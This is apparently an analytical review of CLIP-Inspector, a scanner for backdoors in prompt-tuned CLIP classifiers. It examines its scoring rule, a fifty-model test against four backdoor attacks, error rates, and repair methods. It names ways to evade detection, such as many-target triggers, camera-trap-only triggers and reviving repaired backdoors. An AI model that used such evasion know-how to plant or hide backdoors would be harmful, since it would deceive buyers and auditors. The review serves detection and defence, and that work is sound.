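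A provider could also plant eleven triggers with eleven different targets. If they all worked equally well, none of the 50 classes would score above 1.88. This is a gap in the rule, but an attacker might not be able to exploit it without losing clean accuracy or weakening the backdoors.

Using medians, as Neural Cleanse does, would remove the ceiling. But most innocent classes have success rates close to zero. The median absolute deviation could then be so small that slight differences would make some innocent classes look like large outliers.

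### The missing 50% condition

The printed rule should also produce many false alarms. As with Neural Cleanse, each class in a clean model would have a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2 if the scores were normally distributed. If they were also independent, the chance that at least one of 50 classes did so would be

$$1-0.977^{50}\approx 68\%$$

Real success rates are more uneven than that, with most near zero and a few higher, which should make large scores more common. Standardising also discards the absolute size of the numbers. If 49 classes had a success rate of 1% and one had 3%, with the losses following the same pattern, the top class would score 7. It would also score 7 if its success rate were 95%.

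Jindal and colleagues' clean models don't behave like this. Their highest scores averaged only 0.74, while the highest of 50 normally distributed scores would average about 2.2. The gap is probably due to a validity check that appears in the paper's supplement. In a test on a UCF101 model trained to resist CLIP-Inspector, the target scored 8.97, but Jindal and colleagues treated the score as invalid because the recovered pattern worked on less than 50% of the images. If they also set such scores to zero for clean models, that would explain the low average. The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't include this step.

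The 50% condition can prevent false alarms. In the clean Caltech101 model, the strongest class had a success rate of 33.9%. If the other 49 classes averaged 4% with a standard deviation of 5 points, that class would have a standardised success rate of about 4.5, more than enough to cause a false alarm without the condition. The model passes because 33.9% is below 50%.

Jindal and colleagues don't apply the condition consistently. In the same test, they rejected the UCF101 score, where the recovered pattern worked on 30.96% of images, but counted a textures model as detected at 31.54%. Rejecting the textures model too would reduce detections from eight in ten to seven. The scores in that test go up to 13.32, which is impossible after the second standardisation, so they are probably values of $S$, whose maximum is 14 for 50 classes. This doesn't change the verdicts, because the second standardisation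 divides by at most 2 and the lowest score they accepted was 6.32.

An auditor who follows the printed algorithm should add the condition. On Caltech101, a cutoff of 50% alone would have been enough, since every true target was above 73% and no other class was above 34%. Eleven targets are not a problem for an absolute cutoff, as they are for the outlier rule, but the cutoff still needs adjusting when there are few classes. In a four-class model, each class receives an average of 25% of the unrelated pictures before anyone adds a pattern, and in a two-class model one class always receives at least half. With the condition added, CLIP-Inspector will also miss a backdoor if the search recovers only a weak version of its trigger.

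### Time, access and the choice of pictures

CLIP-Inspector scans 50 classes in under an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, or less than 72 seconds per class on average. A much longer class list could require a lot of computation, because a CoCoOp model computes a separate prompt for each combination of image and class. With 50 classes, each batch of 32 images requires 1,600 passes through the text encoder.

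Scanning 1,000 classes together would require 20 times as many searches, each with 20 times as many prompts, so a scan could take up to 400 hours. Splitting the classes into 20 groups of 50 would cut the time to under 20 hours and still cover every possible target. However, each group would need its own verdict, which creates more chances for a false alarm, so the 50% condition would matter even more.

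The search also needs the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on a classifier that the provider offers only as an online service.

A provider could also try to evade a scan that uses unrelated pictures by training the model to respond to the trigger only in camera-trap photographs. The agency could guard against this by giving the auditor some of its own photographs for a second scan. It wouldn't have to label them, since the search doesn't use the images' true classes.

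## The fifty-model test: accuracy by attack and dataset

Jindal and colleagues ran CLIP-Inspector, Pixel Backdoor and Neural Cleanse on the same fifty CoCoOp models, forty with a backdoor and ten without. This experiment is the main evidence that an auditor can detect a backdoor in a prompt-tuned CLIP model, and there is very little other evidence so far.

### Fifty models, three detectors

The models cover ten of the eleven datasets from the BadCLIP paper, all except the car photographs. Jindal and colleagues split each dataset's classes in half, as Bai and colleagues did, then trained on one half (the seen classes) and kept the other for testing. On each dataset they trained one clean model and four backdoored ones, one each with BadCLIP, Blended, SIBA and WaNet. Each combination of dataset and attack therefore has only one model and one target class, which is always a seen class.

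Blended, SIBA and WaNet come from research on ordinary image classifiers. Jindal and colleagues adapted them by adding the trigger to 10% of the training images and labelling those images as the target class. Both encoders stayed frozen, so all four backdoors are in the context vectors and the meta-network.

Each detector received the same 1,000 unrelated photographs and the same candidate classes. Seven of the datasets had 50 candidates each. The other three have fewer than 50 classes, so all of their classes were candidates (47 for textures, 37 for pets and 10 for satellite images). A detector flagged a model if at least one class had an anomaly score of 2 or more.

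### The overall result

The AUROC was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Pairing each of the forty backdoored models with each of the ten clean ones gives 400 pairs. CLIP-Inspector gave the backdoored model the higher score in about 389 of them, Pixel Backdoor in about 275 and Neural Cleanse in 198, which is no better than chance.

The detectors also had to identify the target class. In the table below, a false alarm is a class that a detector flagged but that was not a backdoor's target, whether the model was clean or backdoored. Jindal and colleagues don't list the clean models separately, so the clean-model row is the difference between their totals by dataset and their totals by attack.

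| Models (10 of each) | CLIP-Inspector: targets found | False alarms | Pixel Backdoor: targets found | False alarms | Neural Cleanse: targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 9 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 30 |
| Blended | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| SIBA | 10 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| WaNet | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 35 |
| Clean | – | 1 | – | 10 | – | 19 |
| Total | 37 of 40 | 3 | 24 of 40 | 55 | 4 of 40 | 140 |

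Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing. It flagged 125 of the 1,776 candidate classes in the backdoored models, and 4 of the flagged classes were targets. Picking 125 classes at random would find about 3 targets.

Pixel Backdoor did much better than its AUROC suggests. It flagged 69 classes in the backdoored models, and 24 of them were targets. Picking 69 classes at random would find only one or two, so the method evidently detects something real about these backdoors. But it also flagged ten classes in the clean models, about 2.3% of the candidates, which is the rate at which normally distributed noise would exceed a threshold of 2. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a high Pixel Backdoor score comes from a backdoor or from noise.

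Averaged over the ten datasets, F1 for finding the target was 0.92 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.42 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.06 for Neural Cleanse.

The four attacks differ in how they change the image and how well they worked. The last column shows the highest score CLIP-Inspector gave any class in each model, averaged across the models.

| Attack | Change to the image | ASR, seen classes | ASR, unseen classes | Clean accuracy, seen classes | Average top score |
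|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | every pixel, up to 4 levels | 99.04% | 96.70% | 81.73% | 6.00 |
| Blended | every pixel, 40 levels or more at its strongest | 99.73% | 97.65% | 81.68% | 6.05 |
| SIBA | 1,600 pixels, up to 8 levels | 66.30% | 52.18% | 75.91% | 6.04 |
| WaNet | shifts pixels instead of recolouring them | 92.52% | 81.64% | 82.08% | 5.27 |
| None (clean models) | – | – | – | 82.19% | 0.74 |

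CLIP-Inspector's search allows every pixel to change by up to 4 levels, so of the four attacks' triggers, it can produce only BadCLIP's. It still found 28 of the 30 targets of the other three attacks.

### BadCLIP

CLIP-Inspector found nine of the ten BadCLIP targets with no false alarms, missing only the satellite model.

Pixel Backdoor found the target in six of the ten BadCLIP models. Jindal and colleagues argue that a search for a few changed pixels can't recover a faint, image-wide trigger, so one would expect fewer. They may be right about the trigger itself, but a BadCLIP model evidently also responds to some patterns made of strong changes to fewer pixels. With only ten models, the difference between nine and six could also be luck. If the two detectors were equally good at finding BadCLIP targets, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

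### Blended: strong noise, found by a faint search

Blended mixes the same random noise into every image. At its strongest, the noise changes pixels by at least 40 levels, ten times what CLIP-Inspector's search allows. The backdoor worked on nearly every triggered image, including those from unseen classes.

CLIP-Inspector still found all ten targets. It only needs to find a faint pattern that has the same effect on the meta-network as the noise, not the noise itself. The noise is strong, but the attacker draws it at random, so for any given backdoor some of its pixel changes help and others work against it, whereas the search can choose a helpful direction for every pixel.

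A rough calculation shows how much the direction of the changes can matter. Suppose the margin of the target class responds equally strongly to all 150,528 colour values, and the noise changes each value by 40 levels in a random direction. Most of the changes cancel, leaving a typical net effect of $40\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 15,500 units. A pattern that changes every value by only 4 levels, but always in the direction that raises the margin, has an effect of $4\times150{,}528$, or about 602,000 units, which is 39 times as much. This factor is only an illustration, because a real encoder isn't linear and training makes a Blended model respond to this noise more than the calculation assumes.

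Pixel Backdoor also found all ten Blended targets. Its top score averaged 8.70 on these models, compared with 3.92 on BadCLIP models, 3.81 on SIBA models and 2.99 on WaNet models. The patterns it recovered from the Blended models were much less visible than those from the others, so small changes were enough to activate these backdoors. For an auditor worried only about strong visible noise, CLIP-Inspector would detect little more than Pixel Backdoor, though it would still raise fewer false alarms and run much faster.

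### SIBA: flagged even where the attack mostly fails

SIBA (Sparse and Invisible Backdoor Attack) changes only a few pixels, and only faintly, so the meta-network has a weak signal to learn from. Jindal and colleagues note that changing more pixels would make the attack more effective, but the trigger would no longer be sparse.

The success rate varied widely between datasets. On seen classes, it was 94.67% for satellite images and 94.14% for human actions, but 48.04% for pets, 30.48% for scenes and 19.90% for ImageNet. On unseen classes of aircraft, it was 13.38%.

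CLIP-Inspector found all ten SIBA targets, including the one on ImageNet, without a false alarm. As on Caltech101, its search could produce a pattern that activated the backdoor more strongly than the attacker's trigger. Even at half the trigger's strength per pixel, a pattern covering the whole image can contain about 16 times as much total change.

CLIP-Inspector flagged a model whose trigger failed four times in five and missed one whose trigger worked on 99.95% of images, so attack success rate is a poor guide to which backdoored models are hard to detect. Flagging weak backdoors is useful to a buyer, who would want to avoid a provider that tried to plant one even if the attempt mostly failed.

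The SIBA models also lost accuracy on ordinary images, averaging 75.91% on seen classes, compared with 82.19% for the clean models. On textures, they fell from 75.60% to 61.47%. One possible reason is that CLIP represents an image with a SIBA trigger almost the same way as the original, so training on it with the wrong label makes the model assign some ordinary images to the target class too. If so, CLIP-Inspector may have detected a general bias towards the target class in some of these models rather than a response to the trigger. Counting how many unrelated images each model assigns to its target class without a trigger would settle this, but Jindal and colleagues don't report that number.

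### WaNet: bending the image

WaNet adds nothing to the image. It lays a coarse grid over the picture, in this experiment 4 × 4 points, and uses small shifts at those points to create a smooth warp that moves every pixel slightly. If $u(p)$ is the shift at position $p$, the warped image is roughly

$$x'(p)=x\big(p+u(p)\big)\approx x(p)+\nabla x(p)\cdot u(p)$$

where $\nabla x(p)$ is how quickly the brightness changes from pixel to pixel at that point. In an even patch of sky it is close to zero, so the warp changes nothing there. At the edge of a wing, where brightness might rise by 30 levels per pixel, a shift of one pixel changes the value by 30 levels.

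The same warp therefore changes brightness differently in every picture, often by much more than CLIP-Inspector allows, so no single pattern added to all the images can reproduce it. The search can succeed only if some fixed pattern happens to move the image vectors in roughly the same direction as the warp does.

The attacker also trains a WaNet model to respond to one specific warp rather than to distortion in general. In each training step, an image has a 70% chance of staying unchanged, a 10% chance of getting the attacker's warp and the target label, and a 20% chance of getting a randomly altered version of that warp while keeping its true label.

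Both features should make WaNet the hardest of the four attacks for CLIP-Inspector to detect, and the results are consistent with that. CLIP-Inspector found eight of the ten WaNet targets, and the average top score was 5.27 instead of about 6. However, two misses are too few to establish a real difference. If CLIP-Inspector were equally good at finding WaNet and Blended targets, results at least as far apart as 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 would occur about 47% of the time.

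The case is clearer for Pixel Backdoor, which found ten Blended targets but only two WaNet targets. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The WaNet result differs sharply from the one in ordinary classifiers, where Pixel Backdoor detected four WaNet backdoors, though Jindal and colleagues gave it a shorter search and unrelated pictures.

### Recovering the trigger or finding a weak spot

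These results may show only that one class is unusually easy to reach, not that CLIP-Inspector recovered the attacker's trigger. It can't have recovered the trigger for Blended, SIBA or WaNet, because its search can't produce those triggers. It could have done so for BadCLIP, but the published measurements don't show whether it did.

Jindal and colleagues compare triggers using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how much an altered picture resembles the original in local brightness, contrast and structure. Identical pictures score 1.

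| Attack | SSIM, attacker's trigger | SSIM, CLIP-Inspector's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Blended | 0.506 | 0.934 |
| SIBA | 0.9995 | 0.937 |
| WaNet | 0.938 | 0.937 |

They point out that the two values are close for BadCLIP. But the recovered patterns have an SSIM of about 0.94 whichever attack the provider used, because the 4-level limit determines how visible a pattern can be. Two faint patterns can therefore have the same SSIM even if they are otherwise unrelated. Correlating the recovered pattern with the real BadCLIP trigger over their 150,528 values would be more informative. The correlation between two unrelated patterns would be very close to zero, so even a weak resemblance would show up.

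On Caltech101, each attack made the target class much easier to reach than it was in the clean model. That is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as clean models don't have classes that are just as easy to reach. However, one clean model in the experiment apparently had such a class.

### The three errors, and a fourth the headline leaves out

Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector was right about 47 of the 50 models. It flagged the clean aircraft model, and it passed the satellite model with a BadCLIP backdoor and the texture model with a WaNet backdoor. It therefore flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and passed 9 of the 10 clean ones. (Their conclusion credits it with detecting 94% of poisoned models, but 94% is the accuracy over all fifty. Among the backdoored models the rate is 95%.)

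CLIP-Inspector identified only 37 targets, so it must have flagged one backdoored model because of the wrong class. The tables show that this was the WaNet satellite model. CLIP-Inspector missed two targets on the satellite data and two among the WaNet models. The three errors account for one miss in each group, and only the WaNet satellite model can account for the other miss in both groups. The single satellite false alarm and the single WaNet false alarm must then be the same innocent class, and that class caused the flag.

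An auditor would have rejected that model for the wrong reason. This matters mainly to a buyer who wants to repair the model rather than return it, because the repair relies on the pattern recovered for the suspected class. Counting that model as an error gives 46 correct results out of 50. CLIP-Inspector also flagged a non-target class alongside the true target in the Blended aircraft model.

The errors are concentrated in a few datasets. The accuracy columns show how well the clean models did.

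| Dataset | Candidate classes | Clean accuracy, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | CLIP-Inspector: targets found of 4 | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 50 | 98.19% | 93.12% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 75.60% | 50.46% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 91.14% | 47.54% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 50 | 37.15% | 31.97% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
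| Food101 | 50 | 90.26% | 90.93% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 76.05% | 69.39% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Flowers102 | 50 | 94.30% | 73.62% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 95.68% | 96.66% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50 | 79.46% | 75.54% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 50 | 84.06% | 73.62% | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The older methods follow a different pattern. Pixel Backdoor found all four targets on the scenes dataset, but it also wrongly flagged ten classes there, more than on any other dataset. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 37 classes on the flowers dataset and none on Caltech101.

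### Do poorly separated classes explain the errors?

Jindal and colleagues attribute the three errors to datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. They point to low accuracy on unseen classes, which is indeed lowest in the three datasets with errors. If the errors had fallen at random among the fifty models, all three would have landed in those datasets about 2% of the time. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence for it.

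An aircraft classifier has to assign a photograph of a teapot to one of 50 kinds of aircraft, and none of them fits. The photograph's similarities to the 50 classes may be nearly equal, so a very faint pattern could push most unrelated pictures into the same class, even without a backdoor. This could have happened in the clean aircraft model.

Other results fit the explanation less well. The aircraft models are by far the least accurate, yet CLIP-Inspector found all four of their targets. The pet, flower and food datasets also have similar-looking classes, and CLIP-Inspector made no errors on them. Clean satellite models, by contrast, correctly classify over 90% of seen-class images on average.

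The missed BadCLIP satellite model suggests a different cause. In a separate test on BadCLIP models, CLIP-Inspector recovered a pattern for the satellite target that sent 99.6% of unrelated images to that class. If this was the same model, the search had found an almost perfect trigger and the scoring caused the miss. With ten candidate classes, the highest possible score is 3. If two non-target classes were as easy to reach as the target, all three would score about 1.53, below the threshold of 2.

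Neural Cleanse's result for the same target is consistent with this. The trigger it recovered was almost invisible (SSIM 0.9999), but the target didn't stand out from the other nine classes, probably because some of them were also easy to reach.

Poor separation and a short class list may both have contributed, but the satellite models have both problems, so they can't show which mattered more. Rescanning the same satellite model with forty unrelated class names added would show whether the short list was the main problem.

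Jindal and colleagues also argue that this weakness is minor, since a model that can't separate its classes performs poorly and isn't worth backdooring. The models that CLIP-Inspector missed don't support this. The satellite model with the BadCLIP backdoor was 91.40% accurate on seen classes and assigned 99.95% of triggered images to the target class. The texture model with the WaNet backdoor was 75.48% accurate, about the same as its clean counterpart, and its trigger worked on 80.07% of images. A client who needed only the seen classes would have had no reason to reject either model.

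### How much fifty models can show

The 94% accuracy should be compared with 80%, which a detector would get on this set by flagging every model. The average of the accuracies on backdoored models (95%) and clean models (90%) is 92.5%, compared with 50% for flagging every model.

The sample is also small. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
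|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all models | 47 of 50 | 83–99% |
| Backdoored models flagged | 38 of 40 | 83–99% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

The false-alarm rate is the least reliable number in the experiment, because one error in ten clean models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, Jindal and colleagues would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

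The intervals probably understate the true uncertainty because they assume the fifty models are independent, but each group of five shares a dataset and a class list, and the errors cluster by dataset. The experiment also has only one model for each combination, so it can't show how much the result would change with another target class or training run.

The choice of threshold is a smaller source of doubt. Jindal and colleagues say they fixed it at 2 in advance, but a chart in their supplement labels 2 the "optimal threshold". If they chose it after seeing the scores, 94% is somewhat optimistic. They also report that performance stays flat above 2, but this can't hold above 3, where every satellite model would pass, backdoored or not.

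CLIP-Inspector's advantage over the older methods is more certain. In the same forty models, it found 37 targets and Pixel Backdoor found 24. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, regardless of how much their misses overlap. CLIP-Inspector also raised far fewer false alarms. The experiment leaves little doubt that it is the best of the three methods under these conditions, but is much weaker evidence of how often its flags would be right in practice.

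### What a flag would mean for a real buyer

Real deliveries would have a smaller share of backdoored models than the experiment's 80%. Suppose the share were 1% and CLIP-Inspector's rates stayed the same. Of 10,000 delivered models, 100 would have a backdoor, and CLIP-Inspector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 clean models, so only about 9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

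This share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The next table shows the share at the observed false-alarm rate and at both ends of its interval, with the detection rate held at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 95 | 25 | 79% |
| 10% (observed) | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 44.5% | 95 | 4,406 | 2% |

If the false-alarm rate were near the bottom of the interval, a flag would be strong evidence against the provider. At the observed rate, a flag would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Jindal and colleagues recommend having people review suspected models and tuning the threshold to reduce false alarms. Repeating the scan would help less, because a clean model with one easily reached class would probably be flagged every time.

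A pass is more informative. At the observed rates, about 5 of the 8,915 models that passed would have a backdoor, so a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.06%. This estimate holds only if real attackers use backdoors like the four in the experiment, on tasks where the detector works equally well.

### Replication and later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the fifty-model experiment, and the code doesn't appear to be public. Jindal and colleagues planned to release it first to security researchers, and to everyone else only after mitigations were in place, so that attackers couldn't study the detector. Without the code, it is harder to check details the paper leaves unclear, such as when the detector applies the 50% condition.

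*Poison-then-Hide* provides the closest thing to an outside test of CLIP-Inspector. Its backdoors stay dormant in an encoder until a client fine-tunes it. The researchers adapted CLIP-Inspector to five of their own CLIP models, which classify satellite and aerial scenes into 45 classes, and it flagged every one. The attack uses a faint trigger that covers the whole image and changes pixel values by up to 8 levels, so it is the kind of backdoor the search should find.

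The five detections out of five are encouraging because a different team ran the test, using an attack that the detector's designers hadn't tried. But the models were fully fine-tuned, not prompt-tuned, and five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The paper also reports no CLIP-Inspector results for clean models, so it adds no evidence about false alarms.

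## Repair and poisoned encoders: what the recovered trigger shows

CLIP-Inspector's recovered pattern sends images to the attacker's target class, but universal patterns can do the same in a model without a backdoor. To find out whether the pattern acts like the attacker's trigger, Jindal and colleagues used it to repair the backdoored models. If the pattern and the trigger exploit the same weakness, training a model to ignore the pattern should also stop it from responding to the trigger, even though the training doesn't include the trigger.

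### Teaching the model to ignore the pattern

The repair begins with an ordinary scan, which gives a pattern $\hat\delta$ for the class with the highest anomaly score. The defender adds this pattern to labelled images from the client's task and fine-tunes the prompt generator to give each image its true label. If the scan recovered a pattern for "wolf", a photograph of a deer with that pattern keeps the label "deer". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the objective is

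$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\hat\delta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of labelled images and $\theta$ stands for the prompt generator's parameters. The repair changes the model and keeps the pattern fixed, which is the reverse of the scan.

Unlike the scan, the repair needs labels, because the model has to learn the correct answer for each altered image. The wildlife agency already has labels for the photographs it sent to the provider, but it would have to share some of them with the auditor or do the fine-tuning itself.

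### The recovered pattern against three controls

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor for reasons unrelated to the recovered pattern, so Jindal and colleagues repeated the repair with clean images only, with random noise, and with a pattern that CLIP-Inspector had recovered for a non-target class. They then measured how often the attacker's own trigger still worked. The table gives their averages over ten datasets. BadCLIP Adaptive is a version of BadCLIP that they trained to respond only to its exact trigger.

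| Attack | ASR before repair | Clean images only | Random noise | Wrong-class pattern | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| BadCLIP Adaptive | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| WaNet | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
| Average | 84.4% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 6.1% |

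Clean accuracy barely moved. It averaged 80.6% before the repair and 80.8% after it, and the controls ended between 80.3% and 81.4%.

The wrong-class pattern is the most useful control. It comes from the same model and search as the recovered pattern, with the same limit on brightness changes, and differs only in the class it aims at. It still lowered the average success rate from 84.4% to 47.0%, perhaps because training on any faint, image-wide change makes the meta-network less sensitive to others. But most of the backdoors remained, so the recovered pattern's much larger effect must depend partly on the target class.

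### What each attack adds to the evidence

The SIBA result is weak evidence about the recovered pattern, because fine-tuning on clean images worked almost as well and the wrong-class pattern worked slightly better. If CLIP barely distinguishes images with SIBA's trigger from clean ones, training on a clean deer photograph labelled "deer" is almost the same as training on one with the trigger and the same label. The SIBA models' clean accuracy also rose from 75.9% to 79.1%, which fits the idea that they had been misclassifying some clean images as the target class.

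The evidence for the recovered pattern is stronger when SIBA is excluded. Across the other four attacks, the average attack success rate is 6.2% after repair with the recovered pattern, compared with 78.6% after repair with clean images, 63.7% with random noise and 57.5% with the wrong-class pattern.

WaNet gives the most informative result because its trigger is a warp, which no fixed pattern added to an image can reproduce. The recovered pattern still cut its success rate to 5.3%, while the wrong-class pattern left it at 70.0% and random noise left it at 86.5%, slightly higher than clean images did. The warp and the recovered pattern change the pixels in quite different ways, so whatever they share must lie in how the model responds to them.

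For Blended, random noise worked better than the wrong-class pattern. The Blended trigger is also random noise, so a model that learns to ignore one noise pattern may partly learn to ignore another.

### What the averages leave open

Jindal and colleagues publish only averages for each attack, so a buyer with one model can't tell how much the repair's success varies between models. An average of 7.6% could mean that every repair worked about equally well, or that nine backdoors disappeared and the tenth still worked 76% of the time.

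The averages also suggest that the researchers repaired every model with the pattern for its true target. CLIP-Inspector flagged the WaNet satellite model because of the wrong class. That model's backdoor originally worked on 86.79% of triggered images. If a wrong-class repair had left it at the 70.0% typical of WaNet, this model alone would have added 7 points to the WaNet average, but the whole average was only 5.3%. Either the repair used the true target, or the wrong pattern worked unusually well on this model. An auditor who relies on the scan to identify the target should expect some repairs to fail.

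Some of the remaining 6.1% may not come from a backdoor. The satellite models have only five seen classes, so roughly one test image in five belongs to the target class. Unless the researchers excluded those images, classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack.

The repair might also work by making the model less likely to predict the target class for any image, without affecting the backdoor's own mechanism. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this. BadCLIP models lost 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy, and with 50 equally common classes, a 20-point loss on the target class alone would produce the same drop. A useful further control would be to repair the backdoored model using a pattern that pushes images into the target class of a clean model. If that worked just as well, the recovered pattern would have no special connection to the trigger.

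### Acting like the trigger without looking like it

Jindal and colleagues conclude from the repair results that the recovered pattern acts like the attacker's trigger. They use the structural similarity scores, about 0.94 for the pattern and 0.96 for BadCLIP's trigger, only to show that the recovered pattern is hard to see. Two equally faint patterns can have very different effects on the model.

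Two patterns can have nearly the same similarity score but opposite effects on the target's margin. If $\delta$ makes a pixel 4 levels brighter, $-\delta$ makes it 4 levels darker. Both alter the picture by the same amount, so their similarity scores should be nearly the same. But if $\delta$ raises the target's margin, $-\delta$ will lower it by about as much, as long as the model responds roughly linearly to small changes.

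Being about as visible as the trigger was neither sufficient nor necessary for a successful repair. The wrong-class patterns had the same brightness limit as the patterns for the true target and presumably scored about the same, but after repair with them, BadCLIP still worked on 60.3% of triggered images. For Blended, the trigger scored 0.51 and the recovered pattern 0.93, so they look nothing alike, yet the repair worked as well as it did for BadCLIP with the true-target patterns.

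Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a poisoned CLIP encoder in *GARD*. A patch in the centre of the image exposed the target class, although the real trigger was a smaller patch in the corner.

Comparing neuron activations inside the model is a more direct test. In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in each backdoor and found that the recovered trigger made them three to seven times as active as clean images did. But in the two models with larger triggers, the recovered trigger activated these neurons only about half as strongly as the original trigger did. When the researchers disabled 30% of the neurons in one of those models, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original's was still 87.3%. An auditor who tested that repair with the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

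Fine-tuning with the recovered trigger reduced the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models, and fine-tuning with the original trigger did only slightly better. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in four models but reduced it to 10.9% and 0% in the two with larger triggers. As with SIBA, some backdoors are so easy to remove that we can learn little about the recovered trigger from a successful repair.

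Jindal and colleagues don't report a repair with the attacker's original trigger, which would show how much is lost by using the recovered pattern instead. They also don't compare the meta-network's outputs for the two patterns. If the recovered pattern made the meta-network produce the same context as BadCLIP's trigger, this would be strong evidence that both use the same mechanism.

### Whether the backdoor is really gone

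A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired ordinary image classifiers and then briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. After five passes through these images, the average attack success rate had risen back to about 82% and 85% for models repaired with two leading methods. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor.

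Repairs that used the attacker's real trigger lasted through retraining. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after such a repair and 2.2% after the retraining. Repairs that used a recovered trigger lasted less well, which Min and colleagues attribute to features of the backdoor that the search missed. Their improved method also uses recovered triggers, but it pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored model. It kept average success rates below 8% after retraining.

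A provider who can retrain a client's model could plant a new backdoor instead of reviving the old one, but Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model's weights. They added a further change of up to 16 levels to triggered images, which raised the success rate by an average of 66 percentage points. To design this change, the attacker needs a copy of the repaired model or one like it. Changes designed for a different repair method had an average success rate of only 32.1%. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on a repaired prompt-tuned CLIP model.

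The agency may have a simpler remedy. An auditor who has labelled photographs and can fine-tune a prompt generator could train a new one on OpenAI's original encoders and discard the provider's version. This would take more training than the repair, but nothing from the suspect prompt generator would remain.

### A trial on poisoned image encoders

Jindal and colleagues also tested CLIP-Inspector on models whose backdoor was in the image encoder. They fine-tuned all of CLIP on images with one of three Blended-style triggers, without a meta-network or learned prompts, and ran the scan with its usual settings.

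| Trigger | Attacker's ASR | Recovered pattern's ASR | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.7% | 98.75% | 6.15 |
| Triangle | 86.1% | 96.88% | 5.93 |
| Written text | 94.7% | 62.4% | 4.38 |

All three scores are well above the threshold of 2, and CLIP-Inspector identified the correct target each time. This makes sense because the search uses the output of the complete classifier and doesn't depend on where the backdoor is. The recovered pattern worked better than the attacker's triangle but much worse than the written text. Because there was only one model for each trigger, the difference could come from the trigger or from that particular training run.

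The scan detected all three poisoned encoders, but a sample this small is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% (exact 95% interval). Jindal and colleagues say the scan also separated these models from clean ones, but they give no scores for clean encoders, so the trial provides no estimate of the false-alarm rate. They didn't run DECREE, which is designed for poisoned image encoders, on the same models or test whether the recovered patterns could repair them.

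### Neural Antidote: repair without a verdict

A defender can also try to repair a CLIP model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) leave the poisoned encoders unchanged and learn new prompts that make the backdoor ineffective. Each class has its own four context vectors, which are the same for every image.

Training uses 16 labelled images per class. For each image, the method guesses a target by taking the most similar class other than the correct one. A photograph of a deer might get "fox", and one of a wolf might get "dog". The method then searches for a small change to the image that moves its vector away from the original's and towards that of a picture of the guessed class. Finally, it trains the prompts to classify both the original and the altered image correctly. It never searches for one pattern that works on all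 images, and it doesn't compare classes to find the attacker's target.

Kong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet against seven attacks that poison CLIP's training data. The average attack success rate fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 58.86%. Against Liang's BadCLIP, the success rate fell from 98.81% to 0.54%, whereas CleanCLIP fine-tuning left it at 94.44%. The 0.39% average isn't directly comparable with the 6.1% that Jindal and colleagues report, because the attacks, datasets and numbers of classes all differ.

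For the method to work, the vectors of triggered images must lie far enough from those of genuine target-class images for new class vectors to separate them. Kong and colleagues observed such a gap for Liang's attack, which moves the image vectors a long way. Bai's BadCLIP hardly moves them and works mainly through the meta-network. Replacing the meta-network with fixed prompts would remove that backdoor even without the simulated triggers.

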